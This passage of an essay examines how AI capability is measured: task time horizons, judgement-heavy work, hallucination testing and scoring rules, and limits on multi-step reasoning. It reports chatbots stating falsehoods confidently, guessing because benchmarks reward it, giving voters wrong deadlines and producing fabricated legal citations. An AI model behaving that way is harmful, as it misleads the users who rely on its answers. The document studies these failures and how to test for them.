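The two success rates that OpenAI published for October lead to a similar result. Treat the 46% as the success rate at 2.83 hours, the geometric mean of two and four, and the 35% as the rate at 5.66 hours. The logarithms of the odds are −0.160 and −0.619. The second length is double the first, so the slope is

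β = 0.619 − 0.160 = 0.459.

At 80% success, the log-odds are 1.386. The 80% point is therefore (1.386 + 0.160) / 0.459 = 3.37 doublings below 2.83 hours, or about 16 minutes.

The 16-minute estimate is far below the shortest task in either band, though, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The 50% horizon from the same data is 2.2 hours, which requires almost no extrapolation. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours is 12 times as long. At 80% success, METR's results imply a horizon of five to six hours, about 20 times the 16 minutes. The gap exists at both success rates, but Naam's choice of 80% makes it larger and less certain.

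The choice matters even more for Naam's claim that internal horizons are growing far more slowly than the forecasts predict. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, while the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. METR's original chart showed a doubling time of about four months, according to Newsroom America. Any change in what researchers delegate would affect all of these figures.

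Naam lists three replies from critics. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure for converting benchmark scores into METR's horizons, because it combines many kinds of ability. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the model's score as 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Converting from the overall score would therefore slightly overstate GPT-6 Astra's software ability.

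But two points can't account for much of the gap. If scores rise by about 13 points a year, as Ivanov found for the best open models, and horizons double every four months, two points correspond to roughly half a doubling, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about 24-fold. METR's direct measurements also support the benchmark side of Naam's comparison. If Naam used the same internal horizon of 12 minutes throughout, the benchmark horizon behind the 33-fold gap is 6.6 hours, close to the five to six hours that METR's November results imply.

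The reply is much more convincing against the larger ratios. METR's 27-hour figure is for 50% success, while Naam's 26.7-hour figure appears to be for 80%. If so, the ratios of 133 and 177 are about five times too high.

Anthropic may also be far ahead of the other two companies, but that doesn't affect the 33 and the 41, which only compare models from the same company.

The third reply is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the bug is in someone else's system, or for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow. METR checks that at least one person can complete each of its tasks, but people at work delegate things without knowing whether anyone can do them. If a share u of the tasks is impossible, then

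observed success = (1 − u) × success on possible tasks.

Correcting OpenAI's October figures in this way gives the following horizons for the tasks that someone could have done:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the gap to METR's figures would shrink to between four- and fivefold at either success rate. If more than 20% of the tasks in every length band were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete fewer than 80% of them, so it would have no 80% horizon on the uncorrected figures. This is a serious weakness in any comparison at 80%. Impossible tasks would also help to explain why the 80% horizon has hardly grown.

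Success rates only set an upper limit on how many tasks are impossible. Agents succeeded on 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those were impossible, but as many as 75% of the inference code tasks could have been. OpenAI could get a better estimate by having people attempt a sample of the tasks that agents failed.

Differences in the human times could explain much of the remaining gap. METR measures how long newcomers take, and on a few real fixes they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If its estimates fit researchers working on their own systems, a task that takes them 16 minutes could take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The upper end is close to METR's five to six hours, so both measurements could be about right.

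The internal figure would then be the relevant one for an employer who wants to know how much time an agent will save its current staff. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* similarly argues that it makes more sense to compare models with people who have the relevant expertise than with the people METR timed. Witkin also thinks the chart supports no meaningful conclusions at all, which seems too strong, since models with longer horizons have also done better at OpenAI's real work. Witkin has a stronger point in noting that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models were from early 2025 or before, but the result suggests that messiness lowers success on ordinary work too.

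### Work that no program can score

OpenAI's agents and Epoch's test both involve some work that calls for judgement, but two tasks in METR's November results consist almost entirely of such work. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards such tests, found the results unsurprising and called for much more work of this kind.

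Results like these support a widely held view that AI is improving only at verifiable tasks. Reinforcement learning depends on quick, accurate scores, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing, and experts may disagree even then. On this view, models will become superhuman at mathematics and programming while most other work still depends on people.

Epoch found better results on well-defined coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks. Some of the evidence from inside OpenAI fits this pattern. The Rundown AI reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens agents wrote.

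Yet OpenAI's most extreme success rates don't follow this pattern. Agents succeeded on only 25% of the inference code tasks, even though such code is fairly easy to check by running and timing it. They did far better at monitoring training runs, which involves judging whether an odd-looking curve matters. Ranking these two kinds of task by verifiability alone would have put them in the wrong order. They may also have differed in length and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verifiability.

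Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people have confused AI being worse at harder-to-verify tasks with AI not improving quickly at them. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. Todd treats verifiability as a matter of degree, and argues that the usual training methods still work when feedback is slow or noisy, but take longer, and that models carry over some of what they learn from tasks that are easy to check. Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

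We can't use METR's results to decide between these views, because they describe models at a single time. To tell whether models are catching up, we need repeated measurements on the same kind of task. Todd's best example is LMCA, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research with more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and the benchmark measures how closely their scores agree. The models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

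That is strong evidence against the claim that models make progress only on tasks that can be checked automatically. But once the experts have scored the arguments, a computer can easily measure how well a model agrees with them, and a developer could train on those scores. A model's ability to produce new arguments that experts find valuable is harder to check and may improve at a different rate.

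Tests of research taste, the ability to choose problems and experiments well, give mixed results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with high agreement. Researchers would choose the same proposal as the benchmark an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around the model's score is about 50% to 70%, so it did worse than the researchers and perhaps no better than chance.

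Models do better when the goal is already fixed. In another benchmark that Todd cites, they design experiments to improve a result such as a model's performance after fine-tuning (further training for a specific task). A model with better taste needs less computing power to reach the same performance. Scores on this test began to rise faster around the start of 2026. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) mentions an analysis in which AI exceeded a human expert baseline for this sort of experimental taste.

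Their own test, SnyderBench, compares models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions. A model can therefore be good at designing studies and still need a person to decide what is worth studying. This fits METR's result, since designing a useful evaluation starts with deciding what is worth measuring.

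Legal work is a more ordinary test of the dispute, since it takes a good deal of expert judgement and clients pay for it. Todd reports that in March 2026, GPT-5.4 could complete none of the tasks in Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks for agents, and that by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. Todd's links for the two figures lead to different versions of the benchmark, so differences in the tasks or scoring may explain some of the increase.

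A rise from zero to 16% can also result from a modest improvement in the agents' work. Suppose a legal task has twenty requirements and counts as complete only if the agent meets them all. If the agent meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes about 1% of tasks. At 91% it completes 15%, and at 97% it completes 54%. So legal agents may have been fairly competent in March despite scoring zero, and a few more points of reliability could raise the completion rate a great deal. For now, a law firm would still have to find and fix the problems in about five tasks out of six.

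Todd adds that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. Firms therefore expect it to be useful, though they may be using it mainly for drafts and searches that a lawyer then checks. In finance, Todd quotes the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later, Griffin said that agents were doing work in hours or days that had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months. An executive's change of mind is weaker evidence than a repeated test, but Griffin was describing work that his firm would otherwise have paid people to do.

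This evidence suggests that AI is improving at hard-to-verify tasks as well as verifiable ones. Todd's lag of a couple of years is plausible for scoring arguments, where there are three years of data, but much less certain for choosing research questions or designing useful evaluations, where the published results are mostly single measurements. METR counted zero useful designs, which gives no rate of improvement to extrapolate. If METR repeats the task with each new generation of models, it can record when they produce the first few designs its staff would use and how soon more follow. That record would be better evidence about the lag than another benchmark comparing models' scores with experts'.

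## Testing for false statements

A chatbot's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

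A good test has to measure both how often a model answers correctly and how often it answers incorrectly when it could have declined.

### Why models produce falsehoods

A model can learn from its training text that a date follows "was born on". But a person's name doesn't indicate which date, so if the text never gave the birthday, all dates look about equally plausible. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower limit on how often a base model makes errors, by comparing writing true statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid ones and errors.

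Half of the statements to be sorted come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. The base model does the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of errors in what the model writes, err_iiv is the share of statements it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it sorts as valid and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small.

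Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is 0.02. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The lower bound is then 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 − 0.02 = 0.177, so at least 17.7% of the birthdays the model writes will be false.

The bound holds because each kind of sorting mistake leads to errors in writing. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement some probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, it gives them too little probability, and the rest must go mostly to statements it accepts, which increases δ, or to false ones. Very little can go to other rejected true statements, since there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|.

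The number of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a new species. By similar reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This minimum doesn't depend on the transformer design or on predicting one word at a time. Errors in the training text would cause more hallucinations.

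A model can also make errors because it is bad at a particular kind of calculation, even when it isn't missing any facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the question contains all the information needed to answer it.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for declining to answer.

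If an error instead loses three points, the same guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points on average, so the model should decline to answer. In general, if an error loses k points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is greater than k/(k + 1), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the others has a 10% chance of being correct.

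| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with three points off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

Some benchmark makers now give models credit for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, bases 15% of its October index on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy counts for 10 of those 15 points and avoiding hallucination for 5. If the hallucination score is the share of declined answers among the questions a model didn't get right, a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 earns 5 + 4 = 9 points. If it guessed on ten of the declined questions and got one right, its score would fall to about 8.2. It would have to get at least six of the ten right to raise its score.

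But that is one component of one index. Kalai and colleagues think adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want those benchmarks scored differently.

### Accuracy, error rate and calibration

Published hallucination rates often have different denominators. OpenAI reported that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 had an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49% on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. It therefore declined about 5% of the questions. The same result gives three different error rates:

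| Wrong answers as a share of | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| All questions | 49% |
| Questions the model answered | 52% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 91% |

AA-Omniscience uses the last of these, as arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains. In June, the rates were 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. These rates exclude the questions a model answered correctly. Of the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 answered 86% wrongly and declined the others.

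By November, the best rate was far lower. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this Google model, then unreleased, had a rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If it answered exactly 45% correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 2.3% of all questions and declined nearly 53%. Such a model would be very careful, but it would often leave users without an answer. The November figure isn't directly comparable with the June ones, because Artificial Analysis had since removed saturated and public questions, added new ones and corrected faulty ones.

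A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence and about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence. To measure calibration, a tester asks the model for its confidence in each answer, groups the answers by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right.

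A calibrated model isn't necessarily accurate. One that gets 46% of questions right and gives 46% as its confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user pick out the right answers. A useful model also has to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. If a model is right on only 70% of the answers it rates at 90%, it will still answer those questions under the 75% rule, and lose an average of 0.2 points on each.

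### Running a test

To test short answers, a tester can write perhaps a hundred questions from the field where people will use the chatbot. Most should have one answer that is easy to check, and a few should have no findable answer. The instructions should allow "I don't know" and state the penalty for errors, since the right confidence threshold for answering depends on that penalty. The tester then reports right, wrong and declined answers separately.

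Asking each question several times in fresh conversations helps expose false statements. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, even a tester who doesn't know the right one can tell that at least two are wrong. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best score was 92.4%, by a rival's model. Repetition doesn't catch an error that the model makes every time, so the tester still needs the correct answers.

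Long answers mix true and false statements, so testers split them into separate claims and check each one. Error rates can differ a lot depending on whether testers count claims or whole responses. Aigazine gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which show that 0.8% of claims were incorrect but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. These figures are consistent with each other if a typical response has seven or eight claims. At the same error rate per claim, a report with 50 claims would have a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim, assuming errors are independent.

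A model can also lower its error rate by saying less, so the tester should count correct claims too. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, so very little of the improvement came from shorter answers.

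OpenAI's later test found that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were false, about a quarter of the 4.5% found for the same model in the earlier test, although both tests aimed to reflect ordinary ChatGPT use. Different prompts or a different grader could explain the gap. In the later test, the rate fell from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 0.8% for GPT-5.2. Comparing that 0.8% with the earlier test's 4.5% would make the improvement look more than fivefold.

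OpenAI has reported relative improvements for its newer models. It said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). Responses with a factual error were about 68% less common with August's GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026). We can't multiply these reductions, because one counts claims and the other counts responses. They also don't give the remaining error rate, since a fall from 10% to 3.2% and a fall from 1% to 0.32% are both reductions of 68%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes GPT-6 Astra's factuality as state of the art and says that the two cheaper models benefit from the same advances. To use that information, a buyer would need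 the error rate on questions like their own.

Citations need a separate check because a real-looking reference makes a false claim more convincing. The tester confirms that each source exists, finds the passage and compares it with the claim. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. More lawyers were probably using models and more people were looking for the errors, so the increase doesn't show that models got worse.

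### Seven chatbots on how to vote

In October 2026, a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots with real voters' questions. On questions about voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated. 5.9% of answers had errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the study for the US broadcaster NPR, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the findings.

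Error rates varied so much between chatbots that few were close to the average. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The other four chatbots (Perplexity and three Google products) averaged about 7%, assuming every chatbot got the same number of questions. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

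Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface that software developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is reasonable, because the software around a model can change its answers. The same problem came up in 2024, when about 50 experts rated five models' answers to election questions. The Las Vegas Sun published the organizers' warning that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbot websites.

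The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. That weakens Anthropic's objection, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders can't judge how close the answers were without seeing it. The simplest solution would be to run the whole test on the websites that voters use.

The study also doesn't show whether voters would do better without a chatbot. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine would be "ecstatic". A fair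 test of voting information would give the same questions to people using ordinary search and compare their error rate with that of people using chatbots.

Accuracy has probably improved since 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that about half of the models' answers were inaccurate. The questions and graders were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even 5.9% is too high for a voter to rely on a model's answer about a deadline without checking the official site.

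A chatbot could also send the voter to that site instead of answering. If a wrong deadline does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold formula gives 19/20, so the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 95% confident.

### What search, reasoning and abstention gain

Search helps most with facts that the model has seen rarely or never. Two OpenAI charts from 2025 compare the same models with and without search. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 3.7% on FActScore, which checks biographies claim by claim. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the rate was 1.0%. On questions about general concepts, where the model made fewer errors without search, search lowered the rate only from 1.1% to 0.7%.

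When a model uses search, its answer also depends on the quality of the pages it finds. In the voting study, chatbots generally shifted to less trustworthy sources when researchers asked about criticisms made by candidates' opponents. Bot Mutiny adds that campaigns and influence operations now write material for chatbots to repeat.

Longer reasoning has a more mixed record. It can correct a letter count, but it cannot recover a birthday that was never in the training text. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reports that o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, hallucinated in 48% of its responses on OpenAI's PersonQA test, three times as often as the earlier o1. Later that year, on ChatGPT traffic, 4.5% of claims from the reasoning version of GPT-5 were incorrect, compared with 9.6% from the faster gpt-5-main. Both had search, but they were different models,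 so longer thinking may not explain the whole difference.

Training a model to decline questions can reduce errors without adding any knowledge. The AA-Omniscience rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't give the right answer. In June, the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2. If a model gets 40% of questions right, lowering its rate from 86% to 28% reduces its wrong answers from 52% of all questions to 17%. GPT-5.5 was four points ahead of GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index, so a stronger model can be much worse at declining. The Decoder reports that OpenAI designed a small GPT-5 reasoning model to admit uncertainty much more often than o4-mini.

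Earlier studies that Kalai and colleagues review found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is right, and developers could use these to make a model decline when it is likely to be wrong. But a model that declines too readily will also withhold correct answers. A tester can measure this by making the model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right.

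### Whether hallucination can be removed

Several mathematical results seem to show that hallucination is unavoidable. The best known is in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gave the original version of the argument about facts that appear only once in the training data. Other theorists have found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

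These results depend on how hallucination is defined. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework defines truth only by the training distribution. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. A correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination, so the 2023 result covers some outputs that people would want.

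Kalai and colleagues' bound counts only errors, but it applies to base models, which have to imitate their training text. They note that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model imitates the text poorly and is useless as an assistant, but it shows that a finished chatbot doesn't have to state falsehoods. A more useful model would answer the questions it can and decline the others.

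This reply convincingly answers the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show that an assistant can be both error-free and useful. Declining to answer prevents an error only when the model has some sign that it may be wrong. If the training text repeats a common mistake, the model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives at 95% confidence. Developers can lower the error rate by raising the confidence threshold for answering, which leaves more questions unanswered, or by improving the model's knowledge and its access to good sources.

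## Testing reasoning over many steps

An early mistake in a long calculation can make every later step wrong. Since 2023, critics have argued that language models therefore can't reason through long problems. Researchers usually test this with a puzzle that can be made bigger without changing its rules. They increase its size until the model fails, using a program to check every move.

A model may fail a puzzle because it has no method for solving it, because it makes a mistake while carrying one out, or because it runs out of room to write the answer. The puzzle may also have no solution, as with some in one well-known test.

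### Multiplication and logic puzzles in 2023

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on compositional tasks, in which the answer to a large problem has to be put together from the answers to smaller ones. One task was multiplication. Another was a logic puzzle about a row of houses, where clues such as "The Englishman lives in the red house" determine who lives where and owns which pet. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* gives GPT-4's accuracy by problem size:

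| Task | Size | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplication | 3 digits × 3 digits | 59% |
| Multiplication | 4 digits × 4 digits | 4% |
| House puzzle | 2 houses, 2 attributes each | 100% |
| House puzzle | 4 houses, 4 attributes each | 10% |
| House puzzle | 5 houses, 5 attributes each | 0% |

To find out whether the models only needed more training, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on the sizes it was trained on, including three digits by three and two digits by four, but got only 2% of problems right with four digits by three. Training on worked solutions didn't help with larger sizes, and neither did training for much longer, including one run that cost $50,000.

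Many of the wrong answers had the right first and last digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it from a small table without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of a problem to similar parts in their training data, and had not learned a general method.

That conclusion is reasonable for those models. But GPT-3 learned by imitating examples, and developers had not yet used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought. The result is therefore better evidence about one way of training than about language models in general.

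### What a transformer can't do in one pass

A mathematical proof could apply to every model with the same design, no matter how its developers trained it. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied function composition, which means looking something up and then using the result to look up something else. For example, a prompt might list everyone's mother and every mother's profession, then ask for the profession of John's mother.

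The proof compares one transformer layer to three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to say what John's mother does for a living. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to send the name "Helen". Faye doesn't know that John's mother is Helen, so she has to send the whole list of professions. With n people and n possible professions, this takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, at least two different lists must produce the same message, and Xavier can't always tell which is right.

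A transformer layer has a similar bottleneck. It gathers information from earlier tokens through H attention heads, each of which passes on a summary of the professions consisting of d + 1 numbers with p bits each. The layer can't answer every such question correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

If the list needs R more bits than the layer can pass on, and the professions are random, the chance of a wrong answer is at least R/(3n log₂ n).

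For example, a layer with 12 heads, d = 64 and 16-bit numbers can pass on 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits, enough for a list of about 1,200 people. A list of 10,000 people needs about 132,900 bits, so the layer would answer wrongly at least 30% of the time.

This proof covers a single layer, and modern models have dozens. Peng and colleagues showed that some tasks become impossible for a transformer with any fixed number of layers once the problem is large enough. Their result assumes a widely accepted but unproven conjecture about computer memory. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) later proved a limit for multi-layer transformers without the conjecture, using longer chains of lookups. A bigger model can handle bigger problems, but some will always be too big for it.

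These limits apply when the model answers without writing anything first. If it writes "John's mother is Helen", it needs only one more lookup. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains more generally that, without a chain of thought, a transformer's number of layers limits how many calculations it can do one after another, but writing T steps raises the limit to T.

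The number of steps has to grow with the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the prompt's length adds much more. Writing out steps therefore gets around the limit on depth but uses more tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes another way around the limit, running the layers repeatedly before writing anything.

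Such results show what a transformer could compute with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. Haotian Ye, who worked on one of the proofs, made this point to Quanta Magazine. So the mathematics doesn't rule out that a model could reason over many steps if it writes them out, but only experiments can show how well real models do this.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

The best-known experiment comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. The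 other two involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. Shojaee and colleagues analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. Reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to zero. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. Performance was worse on River Crossing, with failures at three pairs of people, even though the solution takes only 11 moves.

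Two other findings seemed to support the view that the models weren't really reasoning. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also did no better when the prompt gave them the method, so that they only had to follow it.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) made three main objections. One was that long solutions might not fit within the output limit. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, so the limit matters only from 13 disks upwards and can't explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen accepts that models fail well before the limit, and suggests that they choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But choosing to stop early doesn't explain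 why a model would make an illegal move at move 40.

Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible. With a three-seat boat, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original test counted models as failing when they didn't solve these versions. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and they point out that models had already failed at three pairs.

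The last objection was that models could solve much larger towers if they were allowed to write a program. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data and that their aim was to test reasoning without tools. That is a fair aim for an experiment, but someone who needs the puzzle solved would let the model use a computer.

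Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the output limit, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still struggled at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

The result on River Crossing was very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, in up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A three-seat boat allows far fewer ways across than a four-seat boat, so the model has to search for one.

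Later models have done better. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle without tools. GPT-5 Pro got furthest on the checkers puzzle, and it and Gemini 3 Pro were much better than the others at River Crossing. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 could still solve the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level of difficulty. All six failed at the top level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro solved block-stacking problems by working through them in its chain of thought.

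The collapse was therefore real, but it occurred on larger puzzles as models improved. These results predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so they don't show where the newest models fail.

### Do errors have to compound?

In a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", the computer scientist Yann LeCun gave a more general reason to expect failure. An autoregressive model writes each token based on the ones before it, so a mistake becomes part of the input for later tokens. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is 0.004%.

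Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, identify two assumptions in this calculation. Each step must have the same chance of being right, whatever happened before, and the model must never correct a mistake. Even if both hold, a small improvement in accuracy makes a large difference. The number of steps that a model with accuracy p completes with a success rate of s is

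H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% chance of completing the whole task, this gives a length of 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A benchmark of single steps would barely show the last improvement, although it lets the model do tasks ten times as long.

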